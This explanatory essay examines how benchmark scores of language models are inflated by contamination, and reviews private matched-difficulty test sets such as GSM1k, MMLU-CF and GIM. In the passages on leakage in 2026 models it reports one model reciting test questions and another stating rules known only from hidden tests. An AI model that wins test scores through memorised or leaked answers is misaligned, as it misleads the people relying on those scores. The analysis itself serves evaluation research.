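# Testing a public AI benchmark's accuracy with new, private questions matched in difficulty

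## What the comparison tests and why it was proposed

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key. Researchers put every question to a model, mark its responses against the key and report its accuracy, which is the number of correct responses divided by the number of questions. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. GSM8K has 1,319 word problems in primary-school arithmetic, so a model that gets 1,200 of them right has an accuracy of 91%. HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks and counts a response as correct if the code passes a set of tests.

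Most people read the 91% as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems like those 1,319. The estimate goes wrong if those problems were in the model's training data. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where the questions and answers of most well-known benchmarks have been available for years. A question can have been in the training data only if it was written before the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to that data.

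That suggests a direct test in which the model answers both the published questions and new ones that are equally difficult, written after the cutoff, and kept private. The raw gap is the model's accuracy on the published questions (the public set) minus its accuracy on the new ones (the private set). If a model scores 91% on GSM8K and 84% on a private set of equal difficulty, the raw gap is 7 percentage points. This gap is an estimate of the inflation in the public score, meaning the part that does not carry over to new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

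The comparison of old and new questions tests for inflation, whereas most research on the problem looks for contamination. Contamination means that the model's training data included benchmark questions or answers, so its score may partly reflect recall. Either can occur without the other, because a model can gain nothing from a question it saw in training, and a score can be inflated even if no test question leaked.

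### How test questions reach the training data

The simplest way for benchmark questions to enter training data is direct copying: when developers scrape the web for training text, they can collect the files that a benchmark's makers posted. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list other routes: blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions; the example questions and answers used for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that shapes how a model responds; and deliberate inclusion by people who want a higher place on a leaderboard. Even careful teams can include test questions by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for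 word in a training set for Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish their training data. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

Developers usually try to filter out exact copies of test questions, but rewordings are much harder to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one such item for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They then tested several developers' publicly described filters on these reworded pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. A language model judged whether two problems were equivalent.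 In a hand-checked sample, it missed many true matches and accepted few false ones, so the prevalence figures are more likely too low than too high.

A developer can also raise a score by training on questions that merely resemble the benchmark's. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each, including the half with no counterpart in the training data. When reworded items appeared at a rate of about 4 in 10,000, the team's estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, did not change, but this is a weak control because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it. MuSR also showed the largest effect of the benchmarks they tried. Still, this kind of training could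 also inflate scores on a private set if its questions follow exactly the same pattern as the benchmark's.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, uses "benchmaxxing" for tuning towards a benchmark without its test questions and "benchleaking" for cases where the test questions themselves enter the training data. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. The researchers gave two models 89 programming tasks and then slightly altered versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Tuning could explain these drops, but the altered tasks may also be harder. A second experiment gives clearer evidence. It used Terminal-Bench, which marks an agent's work with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appeared only in those hidden tests, as judged by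 an automatic marker, while its predecessor did so on one.

### Leakage in four models from 2026

The same study contains some of the clearest evidence of copying so far. It tested four base models, which have completed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but have not been fine-tuned into assistants. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a test question, and the software stops the model once it has answered. The team turned this off, so the models kept writing questions and answers in the same format, as base models normally do. The team then compared this extra text with the rest of the test set.

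ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out real test questions, whereas a model that had never seen the test set would have had to make up its own. In one run on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it produced completely matched test questions. On HumanEval, it reproduced a spelling mistake from the original, "examble". Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the release page of 5 November, offers the model as "a clean research baseline", by which Baidu meant a single checkpoint with no later training.

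A test question counted as leaked only if one generated item contained the complete question, all its options or its accompanying passage, and the correct answer. The team ignored only differences in capitals and spacing. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked did not count. Because the prompt contained no part of the matched question, a match is hard to explain unless the question was in the training data.

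To see how much the scores depended on the leaked questions, the team then ran the benchmarks in the standard way and marked each of those questions wrong, while still counting it in the total.

| Base model (developer) | GSM8K leaked | GSM8K score, before → after | HumanEval leaked | HumanEval score, before → after | Average of 20 benchmarks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.8% | 84.2 → 83.6 | 9.1% | 76.4 → 67.8 | 78.0 → 76.5 |
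| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 5.1% | 85.3 → 81.0 | 6.7% | 88.7 → 82.6 | 79.9 → 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 4.4% | 71.7 → 68.8 | 73.8% | 98.8 → 25.8 | 80.0 → 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 80.1% | 91.2 → 17.2 | 96.3% | 100.0 → 3.7 | 85.2 → 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. On the same arithmetic benchmark, one developer's model could reproduce four in five questions, while another's could reproduce fewer than one in a hundred.

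The score of 17.2 counts every leaked question as wrong, although current models can solve grade-school arithmetic without having seen the answers, so the 74-point fall from 91.2 does not measure inflation. The published figures allow a rough check. About a fifth of the GSM8K questions did not leak, and ERNIE's remaining 17.2 points all come from those, so it answered roughly 86% of them correctly, compared with about 92% of the leaked questions. That difference suggests that the leak added only about 5 points. But the model may also have trained on the other fifth without reciting it, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that the absence of matches does not show that training data were clean. The inflation could therefore be 5 points or far more, and only questions that the model cannot have seen would narrow that range.

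The averages also need a smaller correction for WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it. For that reason, all four models "leaked" 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande. Those matches account for half a point or slightly more of each model's average loss, which is over a third of the total for DeepSeek and Tencent.

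### Why indirect signs do not give the size of the inflation

Recitation of this kind is easiest to study in a base model, but the companies behind many leading models do not release one, so researchers studying those models rely on indirect signs. Some methods test only whether a benchmark was in a model's training data. The statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) can establish this, but a positive result does not show whether the model gained ten points from the exposure or none.

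Checking for text overlap comes closest to measuring how much contamination raises a score. An investigator with access to the training data searches it for strings of words from each test question and sorts the questions into overlapping and clean. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, defined the "estimated performance gain" as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean part, and computed it for seven models on 13 benchmarks. The largest Llama 1 model gained 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The weaker Pythia models gained about 2 to 8 points. On two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, no model gained measurably, although up to around half of the questions overlapped with the training text.

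Other teams' results also show no fixed relation between the share of questions that leaked and the points a model gained. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports overlap for 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with virtually no effect on the score. So much of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, overlapped that the researchers could not get a good estimate of the effect. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared more than 20 models on contaminated and clean questions and found that contamination gave no consistent advantage on MMLU.

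Even when the method yields a figure, it shows only a correlation. Questions that circulate widely may be easier or harder than those that don't, in which case the clean questions represent the whole benchmark poorly. Word matching also misses paraphrases, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, so some questions labelled clean may be contaminated.

Paraphrase tests take the opposite approach. They reword the test questions and look for a drop in accuracy, on the theory that a model which has memorised the wording will do worse when it changes. The theory fails if the model has retained the answer rather than the wording. Singh (2026; a different Singh) examined this in *LeakScale*, a controlled experiment with 2,048 new four-choice programming tasks. The correct choice in each task depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. He fine-tuned two copies of each model,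 one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so that every task had both an exposed and an unexposed result.

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the advantage was still 3.2 to 10.3 points. Someone relying on a paraphrase test would have seen almost no drop and might have concluded that exposure had not affected a model whose score it had raised by ten points. The set-up is artificial, since benchmark questions normally have answers one can work out, and each fact appeared 32 times in each of two formats during training. But it shows that a stable score under rewording is weak evidence that exposure didn't inflate the score.

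In masked guessing, an investigator hides part of a test question and asks the model to restore it. In one version the hidden part is a wrong answer option, and a model that reproduces its exact text has probably seen it before. As a control, the investigator can repeat the test on questions that are certainly new. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports this control for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three restored hidden options far less often in newly generated questions than in three existing benchmarks. This supports using masked guessing as a sign of exposure, but a guessing rate cannot be converted into points of accuracy.

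Contamination detection is also easy to defeat. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods on models that reason step by step before answering. Most of the methods did little better than chance on models with scores inflated by contamination.

### The proposal of March 2026

Reddy and Karmakar developed their proposal from three experiments, one for each of the indirect methods just described. They tested six models on questions from MMLU: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. They call these frontier models, which overstates how advanced the models were in March 2026. The study with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two months later.

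The first experiment searched for text overlap on the web, which served as a substitute for training data that nobody outside the companies can inspect. Reddy and Karmakar drew 9 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 513 in all, and ran a web search for the opening of each. They flagged a question if the search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word strings. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. Nine questions per subject are too few to rank the subjects. The 66.7% rate for philosophy, for example, is 6 questions out of 9, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 35% to 88%.

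They then estimated how much the flagged questions had raised scores, which is the weakest step. They calculate the gain as accuracy × share flagged × 0.4. For all subjects together, that is 0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4, or about 4 points. They attribute the method to Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, but that group's definition has no such constant. It defines the gain as a measured difference between two scores, which varies by model and benchmark. With the factor fixed at 0.4, the calculation only rescales the share of flagged questions. Applied to the 52% overlap that Meta found on Natural Questions, it would attribute about a fifth of the score to contamination, but Meta's researchers saw virtually no effect.

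In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 more questions from six subjects, once as a plain paraphrase and once in an "indirect" form that describes a person or thing instead of naming it. Average accuracy across the six models was 0.615 on the originals, 0.564 on the paraphrases and 0.545 on the indirect versions, a fall of 7.0 points from the originals to the indirect versions. A second table breaks down the same results by subject. Its average for the indirect versions is also 0.545, but its average for the originals is 0.660, which makes the fall 11.5 points. The subjects contributed nearly equal numbers of questions, so weighting cannot explain the difference between the tables. One of the two sets of scores for the original questions must be wrong, but a reader cannot tell which.

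The results for individual models are also inconsistent. GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy and Karmakar explain this as a special kind of memory that retains concepts but not wording. However, a fault in how they extracted the model's answers would produce much the same results. It would also explain why R1 restored none of the hidden words in the third experiment, while the other five models restored between 50% and 62%.

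A more serious problem with the rewriting is that it also makes questions harder. If a question describes a historical figure without naming him, a model must first work out who he is, and a person who had never seen the original would find it harder too. Reddy and Karmakar don't report testing the rewritten questions on people, so their 7.0-point (or 11.5-point) drop combines the effects of lost familiarity and added difficulty. They claim support from their first experiment, saying that the largest drops were in law, ethics and computer science, which they describe as highly contaminated. But none of the three subjects they used to represent these fields is on their own list of the 15 most contaminated.

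The third experiment was masked guessing on the 513 questions, with either a wrong option or a single word of the question hidden. The models restored enough of the hidden text for Reddy and Karmakar to flag 72.5% of the questions on average, which they take as strong evidence of memorisation. Much of this evidence comes from the single-word test, for which they put the rate of lucky guesses at about 0.002%. That is the rate for a word drawn at random from a vocabulary, but anyone who reads English can often fill in a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Without running the same test on newly written questions, we cannot tell how much of the 72.5% is due to memory and how much to ordinary reading.

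Reddy and Karmakar evidently saw that none of this settles how far the scores are inflated. For future work, they call for a private comparison with at least 100 to 200 questions per domain. People would write the questions after the models' training cutoffs and verify them offline. A group of human test-takers would try the questions first so that the researchers could match their difficulty to that of the public ones.

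Each requirement addresses a specific failure. Using new questions instead of paraphrases prevents the model from relying on answers it has already seen. Checking the questions offline keeps them from leaking during the work. The human trial, or pilot, addresses the flaw in the rewriting experiment by showing whether people also find the private set harder, in which case a model's lower score on it is not evidence that its public score is inflated. The plan calls for 100 to 200 questions per domain because 9 per subject was too few. Whether that is enough depends on how small a gap one hopes to detect and on what counts as a domain, which Reddy and Karmakar leave undefined. The plan needs 400 to 800 new questions if the domains are MMLU's four broad categories, or 5,700 to 11,400 if they are its 57 subjects.

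Reddy and Karmakar made the proposal in two sentences of the paper and did not carry it out. Another group had already tried the basic idea two years earlier, in 2024. They wrote GSM1k, a new set of arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K, and compared models' scores on the two.

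## What earlier comparisons of old and new questions found

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, the closest precedent for the test that Reddy and Karmakar propose. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, created GSM1k. The idea came from a 2019 study that built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

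### How the team built GSM1k

People wrote all 1,205 problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that also took that many. In one new problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share he should sell them at to make $24 in total. The writers could use only the four basic operations, and every answer had to be a positive whole number. The team asked for short and long problems in the same proportions as in GSM8K. It estimated those proportions by counting calculator annotations in GSM8K's published solutions, which is a rough guide because the solutions do not all follow one format.

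Trusted reviewers then checked each draft for correctness and level. Next, someone else solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the draft if the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 drafts, 1,419 got this far. Differing answers are a good sign that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, but this filter probably also removes some sound problems that are just hard, since a second solver is most likely to get those wrong.

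A separate quality audit cut the number to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team made a final cut of 170 problems to match the two sets' distributions of answer size. Pay for the whole project came to about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each remaining problem.

### How well the two sets match

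Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two problems can need the same number of steps and still differ in difficulty, so they tested the match in other ways. In one test, 19 people saw five problems at a time, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking out the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time on average, and between about 18% and 22% by chance, so the participants could hardly tell the sets apart. This is good evidence that the new problems read like the old ones, but little evidence about whether they are equally hard.

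A timed test measured difficulty more directly. Fourteen people solved as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes, then did the same with GSM1k. They averaged 4.07 problems on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. (Scale AI's leaderboard page for GSM1k, *Math*, gives the number of people as 20, but 20 whole-number scores cannot average 4.07.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as difficult as GSM8K, or slightly easier.

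There is too little data to say much more than that. Fourteen people solved a total of about 57 problems from one set and 61 from the other. If the two rounds are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference per person runs from about half a problem fewer on GSM1k to one problem more. The test also measures speed rather than the share of problems people get right, so it can't show how many points of a model's gap come from difficulty.

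The last check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models that should not have seen GSM8K. The paper describes both as older than the benchmark. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in 2022, the year after GSM8K, although its training data were older. Each model scored about the same on GSM8K and GSM1k, but the larger version of GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of GSM8K (about 12 problems) and 0.7% of GSM1k (about 8), too few to show which set is harder.

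Pythia-12B, another model in the results, would have been a slightly better choice because it learned from a collection of text that predates GSM8K's wide circulation. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a new contamination test, uses a Pythia model as its low-contamination control for the same reason. Pythia-12B solved 3.6% of GSM8K and 2.5% of GSM1k, and with a different prompt 4.9% and 3.0%. These scores are also very low, so I would not rely on them alone as evidence in either direction.

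 They do hint that GSM1k is a little harder for models, which is the opposite of what the timed test suggests for people.

### What the models scored

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models between April and July 2024. Each model saw five worked examples from GSM8K's training set before every question, and a program took the last number in the response as the answer. They then repeated the tests with a second prompt, which used worked examples from outside GSM8K and a different way of stating the answer. The table gives selected results, with scores in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

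| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Raw gap | Raw gap, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
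| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. With the first prompt, every GPT, Claude and Gemini model either lost less than one point or did better on GSM1k. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems; Phi-2, for example, got just over half of GSM1k right.

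Chance accounts for some of these gaps. With about 1,200 to 1,300 problems in each set, a model with no true gap will usually show a gap of up to 2.3 points in either direction if its accuracy is 90%, and up to 3.9 points if its accuracy is 50%. The p-values that the paper labels two-tailed are actually one-tailed and should be twice as large, so the evidence is slightly weaker than it looks. After this correction, five fewer models have a significant gap at the 5% level, but the largest gaps are still clearly significant.

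The prompt matters more. Llama 3 8B Instruct's gap was 6.2 points with the first prompt and 2.3 with the second, and Phi-3 Medium's gap disappeared with the second. DeepSeek-Math showed a gap, of 6.4 points, only with the second prompt. Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, which suggests that the marking program had missed most of its answers under the first. Zhang and colleagues fairly say that the general pattern across model families is similar under both prompts, but a single model's gap measured with a single prompt is unreliable.

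Automatic marking had a large effect on some of the leading models too. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.4% on GSM1k with automatic marking, but 95.2% on Scale AI's leaderboard, for which people picked out the final answers by hand. That difference of almost 13 points is larger than any gap the study found between the old and new questions. If automatic marking misses a model's answers equally often on both sets, most of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Zhang and colleagues found no major changes when people re-marked the responses of some models, but the DeepSeek-Math result shows that the cancellation needs to be checked.

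The strongest models may have shown almost no gap because their developers were more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or because the models are so good at arithmetic that having seen a question hardly helps. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. High accuracy also limits the possible gap, since a model that solves 93% of new problems can gain at most 7 percentage points from having memorized the old ones.

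### Whether memorised questions explain the gaps

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each model's gap with the probability the model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, averaged per character. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps.

The paper is inconsistent about how strong the link is. The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, so the correlation would be 0.6. The analysis section gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which makes the square only 0.13. The reported p-value of 0.03 fits the weaker correlation better, because a correlation of 0.6 would produce that p-value with only about 13 models, and the study included more than 40 with downloadable weights.

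Some models did not fit this pattern. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the GSM8K text the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet their gaps were almost the same (2.0 and 2.6 points). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that grades each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grader passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they assigned the test text a high probability and their published training data contain a few GSM8K problems.

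So copied questions are probably only part of the cause. Developers may also have collected training problems that resemble GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. *Excess Separability* adds that GSM1k may be harder in some respect that nobody matched. As an independent check, it proposes testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart by incidental features alone. Accuracy near 50% would mean the matching had worked for those features, but showing that the sets are equally difficult would still require evidence from people or from models that had seen neither set.

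### GSM1k after 2024

Zhang and colleagues published 50 of the problems with the paper and promised to release the rest by June 2025, or sooner if three open models of different origins reached 95%. The set is now available on the data-sharing site Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, which has more than 1,000 rows. One of the paper's co-authors uploaded a file there in about March 2025, but the page may have become public later, so the upload date does not quite prove that the team met its deadline. Other researchers have access by now, since the experiments in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) use a random sample of 500 GSM1k problems.

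Scale AI's leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, lists later scores on the new problems of 96.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 95.7% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 95.6% for the open model Llama 3.1 405B. The page has no GSM8K scores marked in the same way, so these figures don't show whether the models score higher on GSM8K. The test can now reveal little inflation in leading models, because a model that scores 96% on the new problems can score at most 4 points higher on GSM8K.

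GSM1k can still be useful for smaller models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the puzzling result that SDAR-Chat, a family of general-purpose chat models, sometimes scored higher on GSM8K than models trained specifically for reasoning. The SDAR-Chat models scored 2% to 7% lower on GSM1k. The researchers assumed that GSM1k could not be in any training data. That was true in 2024, but SDAR appeared in October 2025, months after GSM1k was uploaded to Hugging Face. If GSM1k had also leaked into SDAR's training data, the GSM8K scores would be inflated by more than the drop.

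### Altered tasks and harder questions

Writing 1,205 new problems is expensive, and some later comparisons avoid this by changing existing questions. One example is MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo introduced in 2026 and which includes the 89 altered programming tasks on which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro lost 13.3 and 15.8 points. Lo and Lo took tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, changed either the requirements or the starting code, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change is to require lowercase filenames.

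*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this experiment and found the two drops, using four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. Differences in subject matter cannot explain the drops, because every altered task is paired with its own original. Added difficulty still could, because the comparison did not test whether people find the altered tasks harder.

Remembering the original task can also lower a model's score on an altered version, a problem that new tasks don't have. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who edited a Terminal-Bench task so that it contradicted a rule from the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule. A model that does this on MaxxBench could score lower than one that had never seen the task, and the drop from its public score would then overstate how inflated that score is.

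*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement for MMLU with 20,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them published and half kept private. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the private questions. The 14.6-point difference should not be read as inflation, although the comparison superficially resembles a large version of the GSM1k experiment.

The team deliberately made the new benchmark harder. It extracted 2.7 million questions from the web, had GPT-4o rate their difficulty from 0 to 9, and selected mostly questions rated around 6. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions are rated below 4. Since the new questions came from public websites, models may have seen the originals in training. The team tried to counter this by rewording each question, shuffling the options and, half the time, replacing one option with "None of the other choices".

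Zhao and colleagues measured how much each change lowered the score. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the selected questions before any changes. Rewording lowered its score by 1.2 points, shuffling by another 0.7, and replacing options by another 4.5. Replacing options makes a question harder for anyone, because a test-taker must rule out every remaining option before choosing "None of the other choices". The other 8.2 points of the difference are the gap between GPT-4o's scores on MMLU and on the unaltered new questions. That gap combines the new questions' greater difficulty with any inflation in the MMLU score, and the study's design can't separate the two.

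The smallest models' results also show why a gap between sets of unequal difficulty is hard to interpret. Qwen2-0.5B scored 37.9% on MMLU and 38.3% on MMLU-CF, so it did no worse on the "harder" benchmark. Weak models have fewer points to lose because their scores are closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Subtracting the same allowance for difficulty from every model's gap would therefore make strong models' scores look inflated even if no question had leaked.

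### Using human results from successive competitions

Mathematics competitions produce new questions and human results every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used both to compare the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American competitions, AIME and HMMT. It used the human results to correct for differences in difficulty. If the contestants at a given rank scored higher in 2024 than in 2025, a model that matched them in 2025 should also score higher on the 2024 problems. Only the part of the model's 2024 score above this expected score counts as a sign of inflation.

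On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points above the expected value, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points above it. The differences on HMMT were much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to HMMT being less well known and so less likely to be in training data. This explanation is reasonable and makes HMMT a useful control.

The small number of problems limits this evidence. Each edition of these competitions has 30 problems, so a difference of 10 points is three problems. The number of models above the line is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 60 AIME problems. If the 2024 set happened to suit language models better than it suited teenagers, most models would be above the line together. A difference of 40 points, or 12 problems, is much harder to explain this way. The correction also assumes that contestants were equally strong in both years.

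Balunovic and colleagues searched for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar ones online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. They judged that these problems were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. If models did benefit from the earlier versions, though, the 2025 scores were too high and the comparison understates the inflation on AIME 2024.

### Splitting one pool of questions before publication

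FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, keeps its problems private, which protects them from leaking. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify the results and that the makers can give some companies access and not others. Measuring a gap between public and private scores also requires a comparable public set. The cleanest way to get two matched sets is to write all the questions together, publish some and withhold the rest.

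The public and private halves of MMLU-CF are far better matched than MMLU-CF and MMLU. Zhao and colleagues tested more than 40 models on both halves before publishing either. In 96% of the comparisons, the scores differed by less than one point, about as much as chance alone would produce with 10,000 questions in each half. For models trained after the public half came out in December 2024, a larger difference would suggest that their public scores are inflated.

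Meta's benchmark GIM uses the same approach with fewer questions that took far more work. It has 820 problems, 615 public and 205 private, and experts spent about 11 hours writing and checking each one (Patel, Rezende and McClain, *GIM*, 2026). In one problem, the model is given a letter dated 1955 and asked where the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so a good answer points out that the letter is probably fake.

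Instead of comparing accuracy, Patel and colleagues estimate each model's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Their formula for the expected score on a question is

a × (θ − b) + γ

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and γ corrects for the leniency of the language model that marks the answer. The result is in logits, a scale on which 0 corresponds to a score of 50% and 1 to about 73%. The method makes it possible to compare abilities from two sets of questions even if one set is harder.

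Across 47 combinations of model and settings, θ estimated from the public problems had a correlation of 0.97 with θ estimated from the private problems. The median difference between the two estimates was 0.13 logits, and 5% of the differences were larger than about 0.45. For comparison, switching Claude 4.6 Opus from its low to its high reasoning setting increased its θ by 0.92.

Patel and colleagues note that no model shows the advantage on public problems that contamination would produce, but contamination was impossible because all 820 problems were private until the models had taken the test. The comparison instead shows how far two estimates of the same model's ability can differ when nothing has leaked. This casts doubt on their plan to review any model whose two estimates differ by more than twice the standard error (the typical size of the chance error). The 95% intervals for the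 full benchmark are about 0.05 logits either way. If they widen in the usual way with fewer questions, the threshold would be about 0.12 logits, which is less than the median difference, so more than half of these uncontaminated results would trigger a review.

The method can show that one model's scores are more inflated than the others', but it cannot detect inflation that all the models share, because it estimates the difficulty of the questions from those same scores. If every model had gained equally from seeing the public problems, the calculation would treat those problems as easier and the two ability estimates would still agree. Detecting shared inflation requires an outside measure of difficulty, such as results from people or from models known not to have seen the problems.

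Nobody can split MMLU or GSM8K this way now, because all their questions are public. Researchers have to write new private questions instead, as Scale AI did, and match their difficulty to that of questions other people wrote years earlier.

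## Choosing the benchmark, the models and the quantity to estimate

Researchers who write private questions for an old benchmark must choose which benchmark to use, which models to test, how to count refusals and whether to correct for difficulty. These choices can change the result, so researchers should write them down before running any model. Someone who has already seen the scores can nearly always find a defensible reason for the choice that widens or eliminates the gap between public and private accuracy.

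### A benchmark with room for inflation

As the GSM1k results showed, a model that is already very accurate can gain little from memorised questions. Its headroom is the difference between its true accuracy and 100%, so a model with a true accuracy of 97% has 3 points of headroom.

The actual gain is usually even smaller. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a fifth of the questions, and these are as hard for it as the rest. Its inflation is then 0.2 times its headroom, or 5 points if its true accuracy is 75% and 0.6 points if it is 97%. A gain of 0.6 points is too small to detect with a private set of realistic size.

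The leading models have very little room left to improve on several well-known benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top score is 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers, according to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models. The company dropped GPQA Diamond from its combined index in September because leading models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports several leading models above 90% on MMLU. A newer candidate is HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 open-answer questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to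 Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 5 of its index.

| Public set | Questions | Where leading models stand | Headroom at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.3% | 3.7 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | about 96% on the new GSM1k problems | about 4 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | above 90% | under 10 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 32 points |

Except for GSM8K's, the scores in the table are public scores, which may be inflated. A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond could have a true accuracy of 80%. Its score would then be inflated by 16 points, and the benchmark would be a better choice than the table suggests. A small trial with 30 new questions can give a first indication, since a model that is right 96% of the time would miss about one and a model that is right 80% of the time would miss about six.

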